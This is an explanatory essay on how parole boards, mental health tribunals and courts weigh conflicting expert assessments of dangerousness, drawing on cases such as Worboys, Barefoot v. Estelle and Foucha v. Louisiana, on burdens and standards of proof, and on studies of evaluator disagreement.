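# Conflicting expert risk assessments and when a decision-maker may discount some of them

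## The decision, the evaluators and the question of weight

Courts, parole boards and tribunals regularly decide whether a person with a history of violence can safely leave prison or hospital. Psychiatrists, psychologists and probation officers interview the person, read the records and report on the danger, and they often disagree. The court, board or tribunal must still decide whether to release the person, and it cannot check which expert is right because the experts are forecasting something that has not happened. Companies that build AI models face a similar decision when the people who test a new model disagree about how dangerous it is.

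An *evaluator* is an expert who assesses a risk and reports on it but does not make the decision. The *decision-maker* is the judge, board, tribunal, minister or company body that has the authority to decide and is accountable for the result. *Dangerousness* means the risk that a person will do serious harm if released, as the governing legal test defines it.

Evaluators advise on people in prison or hospital, but their conclusions do not bind the decision-maker. When evaluators disagree, the decision-maker may reject the conclusions of one, or even all of them, but needs a reason that someone else can examine. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which reasons are good.

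### Who decides and who advises

In England and Wales, a panel of the Parole Board decides whether to release prisoners serving indeterminate sentences, with advice from prison officers, probation officers and psychologists. The Parole Board's *Application for Reconsideration by Weldon* (2024), a ruling on one prisoner's challenge to a refusal, describes a panel made up of an independent chair, a second independent member and a psychologist. The panel heard from two offender managers (one from the prison, one from the community), a specialist key worker and two psychologists, one instructed by the prison and the other by the prisoner. Under the rules of the Parole Board (2019), as amended up to 2026, a panel decides by majority. If there is no majority, the Board's chair dissolves the panel and appoints a new one.

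A mental health tribunal decides whether a patient must stay in hospital. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Practice Direction* on panel composition calls for a judge, a registered medical practitioner and a member with substantial experience of health or social care. The clinician in charge of the patient's treatment and a social worker supply reports, and the patient may instruct their own expert.

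An *insanity acquittee* is someone whom a court has found not guilty because of mental disorder. The state then usually holds the acquittee in hospital. In the United States, a judge usually decides whether the acquittee may leave, after hearing from the hospital's clinicians and often from experts for each side.

An AI developer normally decides for itself whether to release a model. Its own staff assess the model, and outside organisations sometimes do too.

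The same person or body can change role from one question to the next. A parole panel's direction to release a prisoner binds the Secretary of State for Justice, the minister responsible for prisons, who is also a party to the case. But *Bailey and Morris v SSJ* (Macur and Chamberlain, 2023) explains that if the panel refuses release and considers a move to an open (lower-security) prison instead, it only makes a recommendation and the minister decides. The current rules also let the minister direct the Parole Board to refer a release decision he dislikes to the High Court. Decision-makers can also have expertise of their own. The psychologist on the *Weldon* panel and the doctor on a mental health tribunal both vote, and tribunal procedure allows for that doctor to examine the patient, so someone weighing the experts' evidence may have formed a clinical impression before the hearing.

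### Hearing an opinion, weighing it and being bound by it

People arguing about conflicting experts tend to mix up three questions: whether the decision-maker may hear an opinion at all, how much it should count, and whether it settles the matter. Lawyers call these questions of admissibility, weight and binding force, and answering one of them does very little to answer the others.

Admissibility determines whether expert evidence can be considered at all. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish case whose reasoning applies well beyond Scotland, the UK Supreme Court set out four considerations for deciding whether to admit it (summarised by the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court, 2016). The evidence must assist the court, the witness must have the necessary knowledge and experience, the witness must be impartial, and the opinion must rest on a reliable body of knowledge. Two psychiatrists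 can meet all four requirements and still contradict each other, so admissibility seldom resolves a disagreement. Parole hearings barely have an admissibility test, because the rules let a panel receive any document or information whether or not a court would admit it.

The best-known dispute over whether to admit expert evidence at all is *Barefoot v. Estelle*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1983. A Texas jury deciding whether to sentence a convicted murderer to death had heard psychiatric testimony that he would be dangerous in future. The testimony was given in answer to hypothetical questions, without any examination of him. The majority let it stand, reasoning that relevant evidence should ordinarily be admitted with "its weight left to the factfinder", who can hear cross-examination and opposing experts. It also saw little sense in forbidding jurors to hear a psychiatrist on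 future danger when they may judge it without one. It found no constitutional barrier to applying these ordinary rules in a death penalty case.

Justice Blackmun, dissenting, started from the claim that such testimony is wrong two times out of three. He could accept relying on cross-examination to test it in a lawsuit over money, but not when a life was at stake. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, called the ruling the "most roundly-criticized criminal procedure decision in modern history".

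Much of the disagreement in *Barefoot* is about whether weak evidence should be excluded as inadmissible, as Blackmun wanted, or admitted and left to the factfinder to weigh, as the majority held. The majority's approach depends on the factfinder's ability to tell a weak forecast from a strong one, and because a jury gives no reasons, nobody can check afterwards whether it did. A parole panel has to give written reasons and may include a psychologist, so admitting weak forecasts is much easier to defend there.

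Courts used to forbid experts to give an opinion on the "ultimate issue", the question the judge or jury had to answer, on the ground that the expert would usurp their function. This rule confused admissibility with binding force. An expert cannot usurp the decision, because nothing can compel the judge or jury to accept what he says. The American evidence scholar Wigmore thought the usurpation argument was empty rhetoric, and the English Court of Appeal agreed with him in a child abuse case in 1996. English courts have dropped the rule.

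A version of this issue arose again in 2022, when the Secretary of State changed the parole rules so that prison and probation staff could no longer say in their reports whether they thought a prisoner was suitable for release. Instead, the minister would offer a "single view" where he saw fit. His department then told staff to refuse to give their opinion even when a panel asked them directly. Macur and Chamberlain held the rule change unlawful. They found that one of its main purposes was to suppress opinions that differed from the minister's, and a party to a case may not shape the evidence in that way.

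The episode also gives some idea of how much a non-binding opinion matters. Between July 2022 and the end of February 2023, while the rule and its guidance were in force, panels decided 9,710 cases on the papers alone and sent another 2,344 to oral hearings. The judges could not be certain what effect the missing opinions had, but they thought their absence might well have led to the release of some prisoners who would otherwise have stayed inside, and to the continued detention of others who would have gone free. At an earlier stage of the litigation, the High Court's *Bailey v SSJ* (2022) quoted an account of parole practice as of March 2022, which said that the Board followed its report writers in most cases. This doesn't prove deference, since panels and witnesses may reach the same view from the same file, but it would be odd to treat advice with that record as a formality.

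### What gives an opinion weight

According to Macur and Chamberlain, the value of a professional's opinion depends on its being honest, candid and in the witness's own words. If a witness trims their evidence to match an employer's line, it loses much of its weight. They also thought that the weight of an opinion depends on the issue. A psychologist might be well placed to say whether a prisoner has a personality disorder but know too little to say how likely he is to be violent, and she may then properly decline to assess that risk. An offender manager who has worked with the prisoner for a long time, sat in the meetings and read everyone's reports may have a view on whether he should be released, and must give it if the panel asks.

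The current parole rules take the same approach. Report writers may say whether they think the prisoner can be safely managed in the community, if they feel able to, but they should tie that opinion to their area of competence and their dealings with him. So it is a mistake to give the same weight to everything a psychologist says.

The Parole Board's *Decision Writing Guidance* (2025) tells panels to ask first whether a piece of information is relevant to the decision and, if it is, how much weight to give it and why. When evaluators disagree, the question for the panel is nearly always how much weight to give each report, since both are plainly relevant.

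### Why no opinion binds

Lord President Cooper, a Scottish judge, gave the usual account of the expert's job in *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh*, which a speech published by the UK Supreme Court (2017) quoted. Experts should give the judge the scientific criteria for testing their conclusions, so that the judge can form an independent view. On this account, an expert who offers only a conclusion leaves out the criteria, which the court needs most.

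*Weldon* shows how far a panel's independence goes. Every professional witness, including both psychologists, told the panel that the prisoner's risk could be managed safely in the community. The panel refused release anyway, mainly because of what he had done after earlier releases, and the judge who reviewed the refusal upheld it. The judge thought a panel would be failing in its duty if it did not make up its own mind on all the evidence. But he added that a panel that goes against the professionals must explain clearly why. The Parole Board's guidance also requires panels to record any professional opinion and explain any departure from it.

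Fairness to the witness also matters. In *TUI UK Ltd (Respondent) v Griffiths (Appellant)* (2023), the UK Supreme Court established that, in an ordinary civil trial, a party who wants the judge to reject an expert's evidence must generally put the criticism to that expert in cross-examination. There are exceptions, such as when the expert makes an assertion without giving any reasoning.

### Discounting, setting aside and the threshold

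To *discount* an assessment is to give it some weight, but less than the others. To *set aside* an evaluator's conclusion is to give it no weight. A decision-maker with a modest complaint about a report, such as that the interview was short, may have grounds to discount it but not to set it aside.

It also matters which part of a report the complaint concerns. A *finding* is a fact or intermediate judgment, and the *conclusion* is the final opinion that the expert draws from the findings. Macur and Chamberlain similarly said that the panel has to settle what they called "staging post issues" before it reaches the ultimate issue of release. These include whether the prisoner was violent in prison on a particular day, whether he has a personality disorder, and how likely he is to reoffend. A decision-maker can accept an evaluator's answer on one of these issues and reject the answer on another,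 or accept all the findings and still reject the conclusion.

An evaluator may conclude that a person has a 10% chance of committing serious violence, but the decision-maker must still decide whether 10% is too high. The *release threshold* is the level of risk above which the decision-maker must refuse release. Where it lies is a question of law and policy, on which a psychiatrist has no special authority. The parole test at issue in *Bailey* was whether detention was "no longer necessary for the protection of the public", which sets no numerical threshold.

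### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a patient in a secure hospital has asked for release. Three evaluators have each estimated the probability that he will commit serious violence within two years of leaving.

| Evaluator | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | Relied on an earlier report, the same one as B |
| B | 10% | Relied on an earlier report, the same one as A |
| C | 40% | Alone saw the records of a recent incident |

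The release threshold is 15%. A and B are therefore below it and C is well above it.

The example is simpler than real cases. Evaluators often describe risk as "low" or "high" without giving a percentage, few legal tests set a numerical threshold, and the Parole Board instructs its panels to treat the period of risk as indefinite, not as two years. But the choices are easier to see with numbers. A simple count of the evaluators favours release by two to one, but A and B drew on the same earlier report, so it is doubtful that their opinions are independent. C's finding that an incident took place is also separate from C's estimate of 40%, so a tribunal could be quite sure of the incident and still think the estimate far too high.

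In real hearings, one expert's opinion sometimes depends on another's. *OO v (1) Central and North West London NHS Foundation Trust* (Church, 2024) concerned a patient whose clinician had supported his conditional discharge for months, so the patient saw no need to instruct an expert. One business day before the hearing, the clinician changed position, deferring to another psychiatrist who had given an opinion in criminal proceedings and was not available for questions. The tribunal refused to postpone the hearing. Judge Church set aside its decision and ordered a rehearing because fairness had required the tribunal to give the patient either time to find his own expert or a chance to question the psychiatrist the clinician relied on.

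## What the decision-maker owes the public and the person assessed

A tribunal may read every report, question every expert and still be unable to tell who is right, but it has to decide what happens to the patient anyway. The outcome then depends on two legal rules. The *burden of proof* determines which side must prove its case, and the *standard of proof* determines how convincingly it must do so. Together they settle who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The decision-maker therefore has to fix the legal test before reading the reports, or they may drift towards whichever test suits the expert they already prefer.

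The standard of proof and the release threshold are easy to confuse. The threshold is how likely a patient can be to do serious harm and still be released, while the standard of proof is how sure the tribunal must be about that likelihood. A tribunal might be 60% sure that a patient's risk is below 15%. Someone who wants a "higher standard" for release could mean raising the 60% or lowering the 15%, which are different reforms.

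### The parole test in England and Wales

A prisoner serving a life sentence first serves a minimum term as punishment. After that, the Parole Board must direct his release if it is satisfied that his detention is no longer needed to protect the public. For years the statute did not say how much risk was too much. In a 2008 case, Lord Phillips, then Lord Chief Justice, explained that the Board had to ask whether the danger of reoffending outweighed the hardship of further detention for someone who had already served his punishment. The Board did not have to rule out all risk before directing release.

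The *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* replaced this with a new test. The Board may now direct release only if it thinks that the prisoner, once free, would pose "no more than a minimal risk" of seriously harming someone through another crime. The panel must take into account his offences, his conduct in prison and on licence (under supervision after release), any evidence that treatment has reduced his risk, and the chance that he would break his licence conditions. It must also have particular regard to protecting his victims. The test came into force on 3 February 2025 under *The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2025*, and the Board was still applying it in June 2026, according to the *IPP Licence Termination Practice Advice Note 1 June 2026*. A parallel section, *Public protection decisions*, sets the same test for fixed-term prisoners.

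According to the official notes to the *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024*, the new section clarifies the existing test, but it appears to do more than that when the two are read side by side.

Lord Phillips weighed the prisoner's hardship against the risk he posed, and the new wording has no obvious place for that hardship. Under Lord Phillips's version, a panel could release a man whose risk was small but more than minimal because he had served many years beyond his punishment, which the new wording does not allow. But no number defines "minimal", so some panels may be deciding much as they did before.

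The leading authority on who has the burden of proof is the Divisional Court's *Regina (D and another) v Parole Board and another* (2018), the Worboys case described in full below. The court accepted that protecting the public may justify caution, but held that this "cannot warrant placing a special onus on the prisoner" to show that he is no longer dangerous. Formally, neither side has the burden. But the panel must be satisfied before it can release him, so if a true tie between experts leaves it undecided, he stays in prison even though nobody has proved that he is dangerous.

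*Secretary of State for Justice v Glyn Razzell* (Cheema-Grubb, 2026) was the first full hearing under the minister's new referral power. Razzell was serving a life sentence for murdering his wife when the Parole Board directed his release in April 2026. The minister sent the decision to the High Court, and the judge quashed it in August (Solicitor News, *High Court quashes Parole Board decision to release Glyn Razzell*). Under the new test, she had to decide for herself whether the risk was minimal, and to quash the release if she was not satisfied that it was. She was not hearing an appeal or reviewing the Board's reasoning.

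Two months earlier, the minister had lost a case by the older route of judicial review, when Eady (2026), in *Secretary of State for Justice v The Parole Board*, dismissed his challenge to the release of another life prisoner. Landmark Chambers' *Zenshen v Parole Board* highlighted the considerable weight she gave to the Board's expertise in assessing risk. In judicial review, the minister has to show that the Board's decision was unlawful, whereas in a referral a judge's unresolved doubt is enough to stop the release.

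### Commitment and insanity acquittal in the United States

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that to commit someone to a mental hospital against their will, a state must prove its case by at least "clear and convincing evidence". This standard lies between the ordinary civil standard (more likely than not, or a *preponderance* of the evidence) and the criminal standard (beyond reasonable doubt).

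The civil standard of proof splits the risk of error roughly equally between the two sides, but the Court thought someone facing indefinite confinement should carry less of that risk because he has more to lose than the state does. It would not go as far as the criminal standard, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so fallible that the state might never be able to meet it. This argument is slightly odd because it treats the weakness of the experts' evidence as a reason to ask less of the side relying on it, but the Court thought the alternative was to leave seriously ill people without treatment.

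Insanity acquittees are in a weaker position because a court has already found that they committed the act. *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992) limited how long this finding can count against them. Terry Foucha's psychosis had cleared up. His doctors thought he had an antisocial personality, which they did not regard as a mental illness, and one of them would not certify that he was safe. Louisiana required him to prove that he was not dangerous, and kept him in hospital when he failed. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the state could not keep holding him as an insanity acquittee for dangerousness alone. Justice O'Connor, whose vote was needed for the majority, left open whether a more narrowly tailored detention might be lawful.

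After *Foucha*, a disagreement about the diagnosis can lead to opposite results even when the experts agree about the risk. The decision did not set a single burden of proof for all states, and their rules still vary.

In Washington, D.C., the burden of proof depends on who asks for release. Pryor (1984) explained in *DeVeau v. United States* that an acquittee must prove her case by a preponderance of the evidence at the first hearing after her commitment and whenever she applies for release. When the hospital proposes her conditional release (release under supervision, with recall if she breaks the conditions), neither side has a formal burden, but the judge must still find by a preponderance of the evidence that release is warranted.

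Leslie DeVeau had killed her young daughter while mentally ill. Three psychiatrists and both of her proposed custodians supported her conditional release, but the trial judge refused it because he was "unable to conclude" that she would not be dangerous. He noted that her illness was recurrent, and that an earlier discharge from another hospital, after a dramatic improvement, had ended in her daughter's death. The appeal court rejected DeVeau's argument that the judge had to defer to the hospital if substantial evidence supported its view. It reasoned that hospitals mainly consider whether release is good treatment, whereas a judge must also protect the public. But it sent the case back because the judge had not adequately addressed the evidence in her favour.

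Connecticut puts the burden on the state when it wants to hold an acquittee beyond the maximum term the court originally set. In *State v. Foster* (2025, published by LAW.co), the state had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that Franklin Foster would be dangerous if discharged. He had attacked two schoolchildren in 2001 while hearing voices that told him to assault a minor. By 2019 he was living in the community on conditional release and doing fairly well.

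The state won anyway. Foster's record of compliance was short, some of the professionals treating him worried about discharging him, and much of his progress seemed to depend on supervision that would end with his commitment. A heavy burden on the state therefore doesn't guarantee release. It matters most in close cases, and the Connecticut courts did not think this was a close case.

### One disagreement under three rules

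In the earlier hypothetical, evaluators A and B put the patient's risk at 5% and 10%, C puts it at 40%, and the release threshold is 15%. After questioning all three, the tribunal has formed a view of how likely it is that C is right and the patient's risk is above 15%. The table shows the result under three rules. Clear and convincing evidence has no official percentage, so the table uses about 75%.

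| Rule | 40% sure the risk is above 15% | 50% sure | 60% sure | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal must find that the risk is probably below the threshold | Release | Detain | Detain | Detain |
| State must prove that the risk is probably above the threshold | Release | Release | Detain | Detain |
| State must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the risk is above the threshold | Release | Release | Release | Detain |

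The first row resembles the D.C. rule for conditional release, and the third resembles Connecticut's rule for extending a commitment. In the 50% column, the evidence is evenly balanced, so the patient's freedom depends entirely on who has the burden of proof. In the 60% column, a tribunal following the third rule must release a patient it thinks is probably too dangerous. This follows from the view in *Addington* that the state should bear more of the risk of error, though the result may look perverse.

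The English parole test also changes the threshold. If "minimal" meant below 5%, even A's estimate would not support release, and the tribunal would not need to choose between A and C. How to derive a threshold from how harmful each of the two possible errors would be is a separate question, which comes up again when the assessments are combined.

### What the state owes to possible victims

A decision-maker also has duties to people who are not at the hearing. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights interprets it as sometimes requiring the state to protect one person from another. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become fixated on a pupil wounded the boy and killed his father, after a long series of warning signs. The Court held that a state breaches Article 2 if the authorities knew, or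 ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it. It found no breach by the police in this case.

Parole panels seldom know whom a released prisoner might harm, a problem the Court addressed in *Mastromatteo v Italy* (2002). Bank robbers had killed a man while escaping, and some of them were serving prisoners whom judges had allowed out. The Court accepted that the state owes a duty to the public at large when it lets violent prisoners into the community. But it found no breach despite the killing, because the judges had relied on favourable prison reports and nothing in front of them pointed to a real and immediate danger to life.

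Italy lost the next case, *Maiorano v Italy* (2009). Angelo Izzo was serving life for a notorious kidnapping and murder when a court granted him day release. Within months he killed a woman and her 14-year-old daughter. He too had favourable reports, but the European Court thought the Italian judges should have been more cautious, given the brutality of his original crime and his later record, which included absconding while on leave. The authorities also learned that he was breaking the conditions of his release, but failed to tell the court that could have revoked it.

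A "real and immediate" risk to life is a much greater danger than a "more than minimal" risk of a serious offence. A parole panel that applies its own statutory test properly is therefore unlikely to breach Article 2, and Article 2 will rarely decide a close case where experts disagree.

Victims' families have much less to rely on in the United States. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), state officials had paroled a sex offender after five years, despite a recommendation at his sentencing against parole. Five months later he murdered a 15-year-old girl. The US Supreme Court upheld a California law that made the officials immune from being sued. It also held that the state had not deprived her of life under the Constitution, because her death was too remote a consequence of the parole decision. The Court did not rule out that a parole decision could do so in another case.

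Clinicians can face greater legal liability than the officials they advise. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A parole board or judge does not take on this duty by hearing the therapist's evidence.

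### The Worboys case

John Worboys, now called John Radford, drove a licensed taxi in London. He told women passengers that he had won a lot of money, offered them a drink to celebrate, drugged them and assaulted them. In 2009 a jury convicted him of 19 offences against 12 women, committed between October 2006 and February 2008. The judge gave him an indeterminate sentence with a minimum term of eight years, less the time he had spent in custody.

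He denied everything until May 2015, about nine months before he became eligible for parole. He then admitted the offences and took two treatment courses. He explained that a relationship had broken down in 2005 and that anger at his former partner had led him to offend.

The reports for the prisoner's 2017 parole review conflicted. The judgment identifies the witnesses only by codes. P9, a psychologist instructed by the prison service, thought in March that the prisoner was not ready for open conditions, let alone release, but by September considered him a low risk who could be managed safely in the community. P12, a psychologist instructed by his solicitors, recommended open conditions in August and changed to supporting release on the day of the hearing. P1, also instructed by his solicitors, found it hard to justify keeping him in custody at all.

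The people responsible for him in prison and on probation disagreed. His offender managers wanted him to do more work in closed conditions, and the local public protection meeting still rated him a high risk of harm. A senior prison psychologist, who had not assessed him in person, was surprised by P9's conclusion and recommended that he progress slowly through the prison system. Several people had raised concerns about "impression management", meaning that he was skilled at controlling how others saw him.

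The panel heard the case in November 2017 and directed his release on 26 December. It relied on what it called a consensus among the psychologists that he was a low risk, and on its own view that he now took full responsibility for his offending and had learned to be open and honest with professionals.

Nobody had tested that view against the available evidence. The file contained neither the judge's sentencing remarks nor the prosecution's opening speech, and it had no police account of the offences. It did contain several references to more than 80 potential victims and to a civil case that victims had brought against the police. The panel did not follow these up. According to the Divisional Court, this is some of what it could have found:

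- The judge in the civil case had concluded that Worboys committed more than 105 rapes and sexual assaults between 2002 or 2003 and 2008. Worboys was not a party to that case, so the finding did not bind him.
- One of the claimants, known as DSD, described an assault in May 2003. That was more than two years before the break-up that he blamed for his offending.
- Police had found what the civil judge called a "rape kit" in his car, including condoms and strips of the sedative Nytol. He had told P1 that he used Nytol only once.
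- He had paid roughly £241,000 to settle 11 civil claims, without admitting liability.

If DSD was right about 2003, the break-up could not have started his offending. All three favourable psychologists had worked from his account of it. Their agreement was therefore weaker support than it looked, because the same false account could have misled them all.

Even the papers on file gave grounds for suspicion. He had told P12 that his offending began in autumn 2006, but told P1 that he committed his first offence in December 2005. His oral evidence took less than an hour, and the panel chair's notes recorded no question to him about his credibility.

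DSD and another victim challenged the release. It was the first time anyone had challenged a Parole Board decision to release a prisoner. Their broadest argument, that no reasonable panel could have released Worboys on the evidence it had, failed. The judges found the decision "surprising and concerning", and noted that only six prisoners, excluding those who had been recalled, had gone straight from the highest security category to freedom in 2016/17. But the panel had detailed advice from three experienced psychologists, knew that it was taking an unusual step and had explained why. The judges thought they would have asked Worboys more questions themselves, but held, "not without some hesitation", that the panel's failure to do so was not irrational.

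The claim succeeded on the narrower ground that the panel had acted irrationally by not inquiring further when the file pointed to important missing evidence. Worboys's honesty was central to assessing his risk, and he had lied for at least six years before changing his story. The panel could have used the missing documents to test his account, and the psychologists could have reconsidered their opinions in light of them. The court quashed the release decision and ordered a rehearing before a different panel. In 2019 Worboys pleaded guilty to drugging four more women, the first of them years before the break-up.

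### The duty to inquire before relying on experts

The judges in the Worboys case objected that the panel had relied on one group of experts without checking the facts on which that group's opinions depended. They did not choose between the psychologists and the prison staff. A panel can weigh opinions sensibly and still make this mistake, because comparing experts, however carefully, will not reveal a document that none of them has read.

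The duty does not require a panel to investigate every rumour, and the panel normally decides the scope of any inquiry. In this case, the file contained repeated references to the missing material, the panel could easily have asked for the main documents, and those documents were directly relevant to the reason it gave for release. The claim would have been much weaker if any of these features had been absent.

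The Parole Board's lawyers raised a serious objection. Worboys had not been convicted of the wider allegations, and they argued that it would be almost impossible to give him a fair chance to contest them at a parole hearing. The court replied that a panel must not decide whether a prisoner is guilty of other crimes, but may use evidence of them to assess his risk and test his honesty. That distinction is clear enough in principle but harder to maintain in practice, because a panel that disbelieves a prisoner's denials has more or less concluded that he committed the crimes. The objection has less force against using the sentencing remarks, the prosecution's opening and the evidence found in his car, since the panel could have used all of these to test his account of crimes he had been convicted of.

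P12 later offered a different defence. P12 wrote that it was reasonable to assume Worboys had many more victims, and that taking full responsibility for past offences is not associated with lower reoffending. If that is right, his dishonesty may have mattered less to his risk than the court supposed. But the panel had treated his openness as a protective factor, so it needed to find out whether he was open.

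The hypothetical tribunal has the same problem on a smaller scale. Only C has seen the records of the recent incident, so the experts may disagree only because they have read different material. Before treating the three reports as a genuine conflict, the tribunal should obtain those records and ask A and B whether they would change their estimates in light of them.

Inquiries take time, which the prisoner usually spends in custody, but they can also help him. In an earlier case quoted in the Worboys judgment, Lord Judge mentioned that prisoners frequently threatened legal action unless the Board obtained more material.

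### The error that nobody sees

If a panel releases someone who goes on to kill, the whole country may learn about it. If it keeps a harmless man in prison for another five years, usually nobody can tell that he was harmless, because his good behaviour in prison proves little about what he would have done if released.

Occasionally a court ruling reveals some of these mistakes. After a US Supreme Court ruling in 1966, New York had to transfer 967 patients held as dangerous from secure hospitals to ordinary psychiatric ones. The sociologists Steadman and Cocozza followed them and found that fewer than 3% had to return to a secure hospital over the next four years. This suggests that the state had been holding many people in far more security than they needed, which nobody would have known without the ruling. It doesn't show that all the patients could have gone home safely, because many stayed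 in hospital throughout.

The institutions around a decision-maker can add to this imbalance. The minister's referral power covers only decisions to release, so no prisoner can use it to get a fresh decision on a refusal. According to the government's *Parole referral power guidance* (2025), the minister can use it for murder, rape, terrorism offences and causing or allowing a child's death, if he believes that the release would undermine public confidence and that the High Court might not be satisfied that the prisoner meets the test. His policy, in the fuller version of the guidance, sets "a high bar" for using the power. Even so, a panel considering a notorious case knows that only a decision to release could lead to a judge deciding the case afresh.

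Prisoners can seek judicial review of a refusal to release them, and had brought many such claims before anyone challenged a release. But a reviewing court generally won't replace the panel's assessment of risk with its own, which is why the victims' main argument in the Worboys case failed. A court is therefore unlikely to overturn an overcautious refusal if the panel gives orderly reasons.

Caution is still reasonable, because the victims of a wrongful release suffer irreversible harm and have no say in the decision. Parliament and the courts can take account of this when they set the release threshold and decide whom doubt should count against, and Parliament has plainly done so in the minimal-risk test. A panel that then gives less weight to the optimistic psychologist out of caution is counting the same concern twice, and the prisoner spends longer in custody than the legal test required.

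## Finding out why the evaluators disagree

A panel that hears two psychologists contradict each other should find out whether they really disagree before asking which of them is the better expert. One may have read records that the other never saw, or forecast risk over ten years where the other forecast it over two. The panel can often resolve conflicts like these without deciding that anyone is wrong.

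A sensible procedure is to check, in order, whether the evaluators had the same records, answered the same question over the same period, used the same instrument and scored it alike, assumed the same supervision after release, and meant the same thing by "low risk". The order matters a little, because comparing two scores is pointless if one evaluator never saw the prisoner's full criminal record.

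### How often evaluators disagree

Some of the most useful evidence comes from Hawaii, where courts in felony cases appoint three evaluators to examine the same person separately. One works for the state's Department of Health, the other two practise independently, and none works for the prosecution or the defence. The psychologists Neil Gowensmith, Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini studied nearly 350 of these cases and summarised the results in *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (The Jury Expert, 2013).

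| Question for the three evaluators | Cases | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the defendant fit to stand trial? (first evaluation) | 241, including repeats | 71% |
| Is the defendant fit to stand trial? (repeat, after treatment) | Included above | 61% |
| Was the defendant sane at the time of the crime? | 161 | 55% |
| Is the insanity acquittee ready for conditional release? | 62 | 53% |

Evaluators agreed least often about release, and some of their agreement must have been luck. Gowensmith and his co-authors calculated that three evaluators giving sanity opinions at random, in the same overall proportions as the real evaluators, would all agree 31% of the time. By a rough calculation from their percentages, the equivalent figure for release is higher, at a little under 40%, because most opinions favoured release. The evaluators agreed only somewhat more often than that.

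Other studies of sanity opinions are no more reassuring. In another Hawaiian sample, all three examiners agreed in 46% of cases, according to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when evaluators agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) that put kappa for sanity opinions at 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.53.

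The Hawaiian evaluators disagreed even though they had no side to please, so a panel should not take a conflict between experts as a sign that one of them is partisan. Lucy Guarnera, Murrie and Boccaccini reviewed the causes of disagreement in 2017. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Why Do Forensic Experts Disagree?* summarises the causes they identified: patchy training, methods that vary between evaluators, different personal thresholds for reaching an opinion, and allegiance to the side that hired the evaluator. The three reviewers also thought some disagreement was unavoidable because the questions are hard and the evidence is ambiguous.

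### Whether they had the same records

The panel can start by comparing the lists of documents each evaluator read. If one list is shorter, the panel should send that evaluator the missing documents and ask for a short further report on whether the opinion changes, and why. In the Worboys case, this step would have given all three favourable psychologists the judge's sentencing remarks.

The record also includes what the prisoner said in interviews. Worboys gave two psychologists different dates for the start of his offending, and anyone who compared their notes could have seen the discrepancy.

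Evaluators who write at different times will also have different records. According to the Parole Board's *Specialist Reports Guidance* (2023), an assessment more than 12 months old may no longer be valid, and one made with the ERG22+, a tool for extremist offenders, is valid for only six months. If little has changed, the evaluator can provide a brief update. Panels should not normally ask for an update to a report that is still in date unless something significant has happened since, such as the prisoner completing a treatment programme or behaving worse.

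### Whether they answered the same question over the same period

Under Hawaii's law, evaluators assess whether an acquittee can "be safely managed in the community". Gowensmith and his co-authors asked 46 certified evaluators what they thought the legal question was, and the answers split almost evenly. The evaluators also ranked 21 factors that might matter. They largely agreed that past violence was important, but no other factor had the support of more than half of them, and about two-thirds of the factors appeared in at least one evaluator's top three. The researchers thought the vagueness of the legal question probably explained much of the disagreement about release.

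The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §704-414* words the criterion differently, as whether release would endanger the acquittee himself, other people or anyone's property. An evaluator who follows the commentary has to count the risk of suicide, so one who considers only violence towards others could honestly reach the opposite conclusion about the same patient.

If the evaluators have answered different questions, the decision-maker should write down the question it needs answered and put it to all of them. The Parole Board advises panels to explain specifically, in ordinary language, what they want to understand. In one of its model directions, the panel asks about the risk of further fire-setting and how the prisoner's psychological functioning affects that risk.

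Evaluators can appear to disagree widely only because their estimates cover different periods. Suppose one evaluator puts the risk of serious violence at 10% over two years and another puts it at 41% over ten. If the risk stays constant, the chance of no serious violence is 0.9 in each two-year period and 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, over all five. The ten-year risk is therefore about 41%, so the two evaluators agree. In practice the risk will change as the person ages or settles down, so it is better to ask both evaluators for an estimate over the same period than to convert one figure into the other.

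### Whether they used the same instrument and scored it alike

Many evaluators use a structured instrument, which is a list of items that they score by set rules. The Static-99, used for sex offenders, relies mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions. The Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), which has a maximum score of 40, requires evaluators to judge traits such as lack of remorse.

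In *Reliability of Risk Assessment Measures Used in Sexually Violent Predator Proceedings*, Miller, Otto and colleagues examined how closely evaluators' scores matched in real American cases, under laws that let a state detain sex offenders after their sentences end. They used a statistic that gives, roughly, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between offenders. It was 0.78 for the Static-99, 0.74 for a similar tool from Minnesota and only 0.60 for the PCL-R. So about 40% of the variation in PCL-R scores came from differences between scorers or other error.

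When two evaluators report different scores on the same instrument, the panel can ask for both scoring sheets and compare them item by item. If one evaluator has missed a conviction, that score can be corrected. If they disagree on the item on remorse, no document is likely to settle it, but the panel knows to ask about it at the hearing.

Risk assessments are harder to compare when the evaluators used different instruments. The Parole Board notes that forensic psychologists tend to favour structured tools, while psychiatrists rely more on clinical judgment and only sometimes use a structured tool. It also tells panels not to order a particular tool except in unusual cases, because the choice belongs to the specialist. A panel can still ask each evaluator why they chose their method and what it leaves out.

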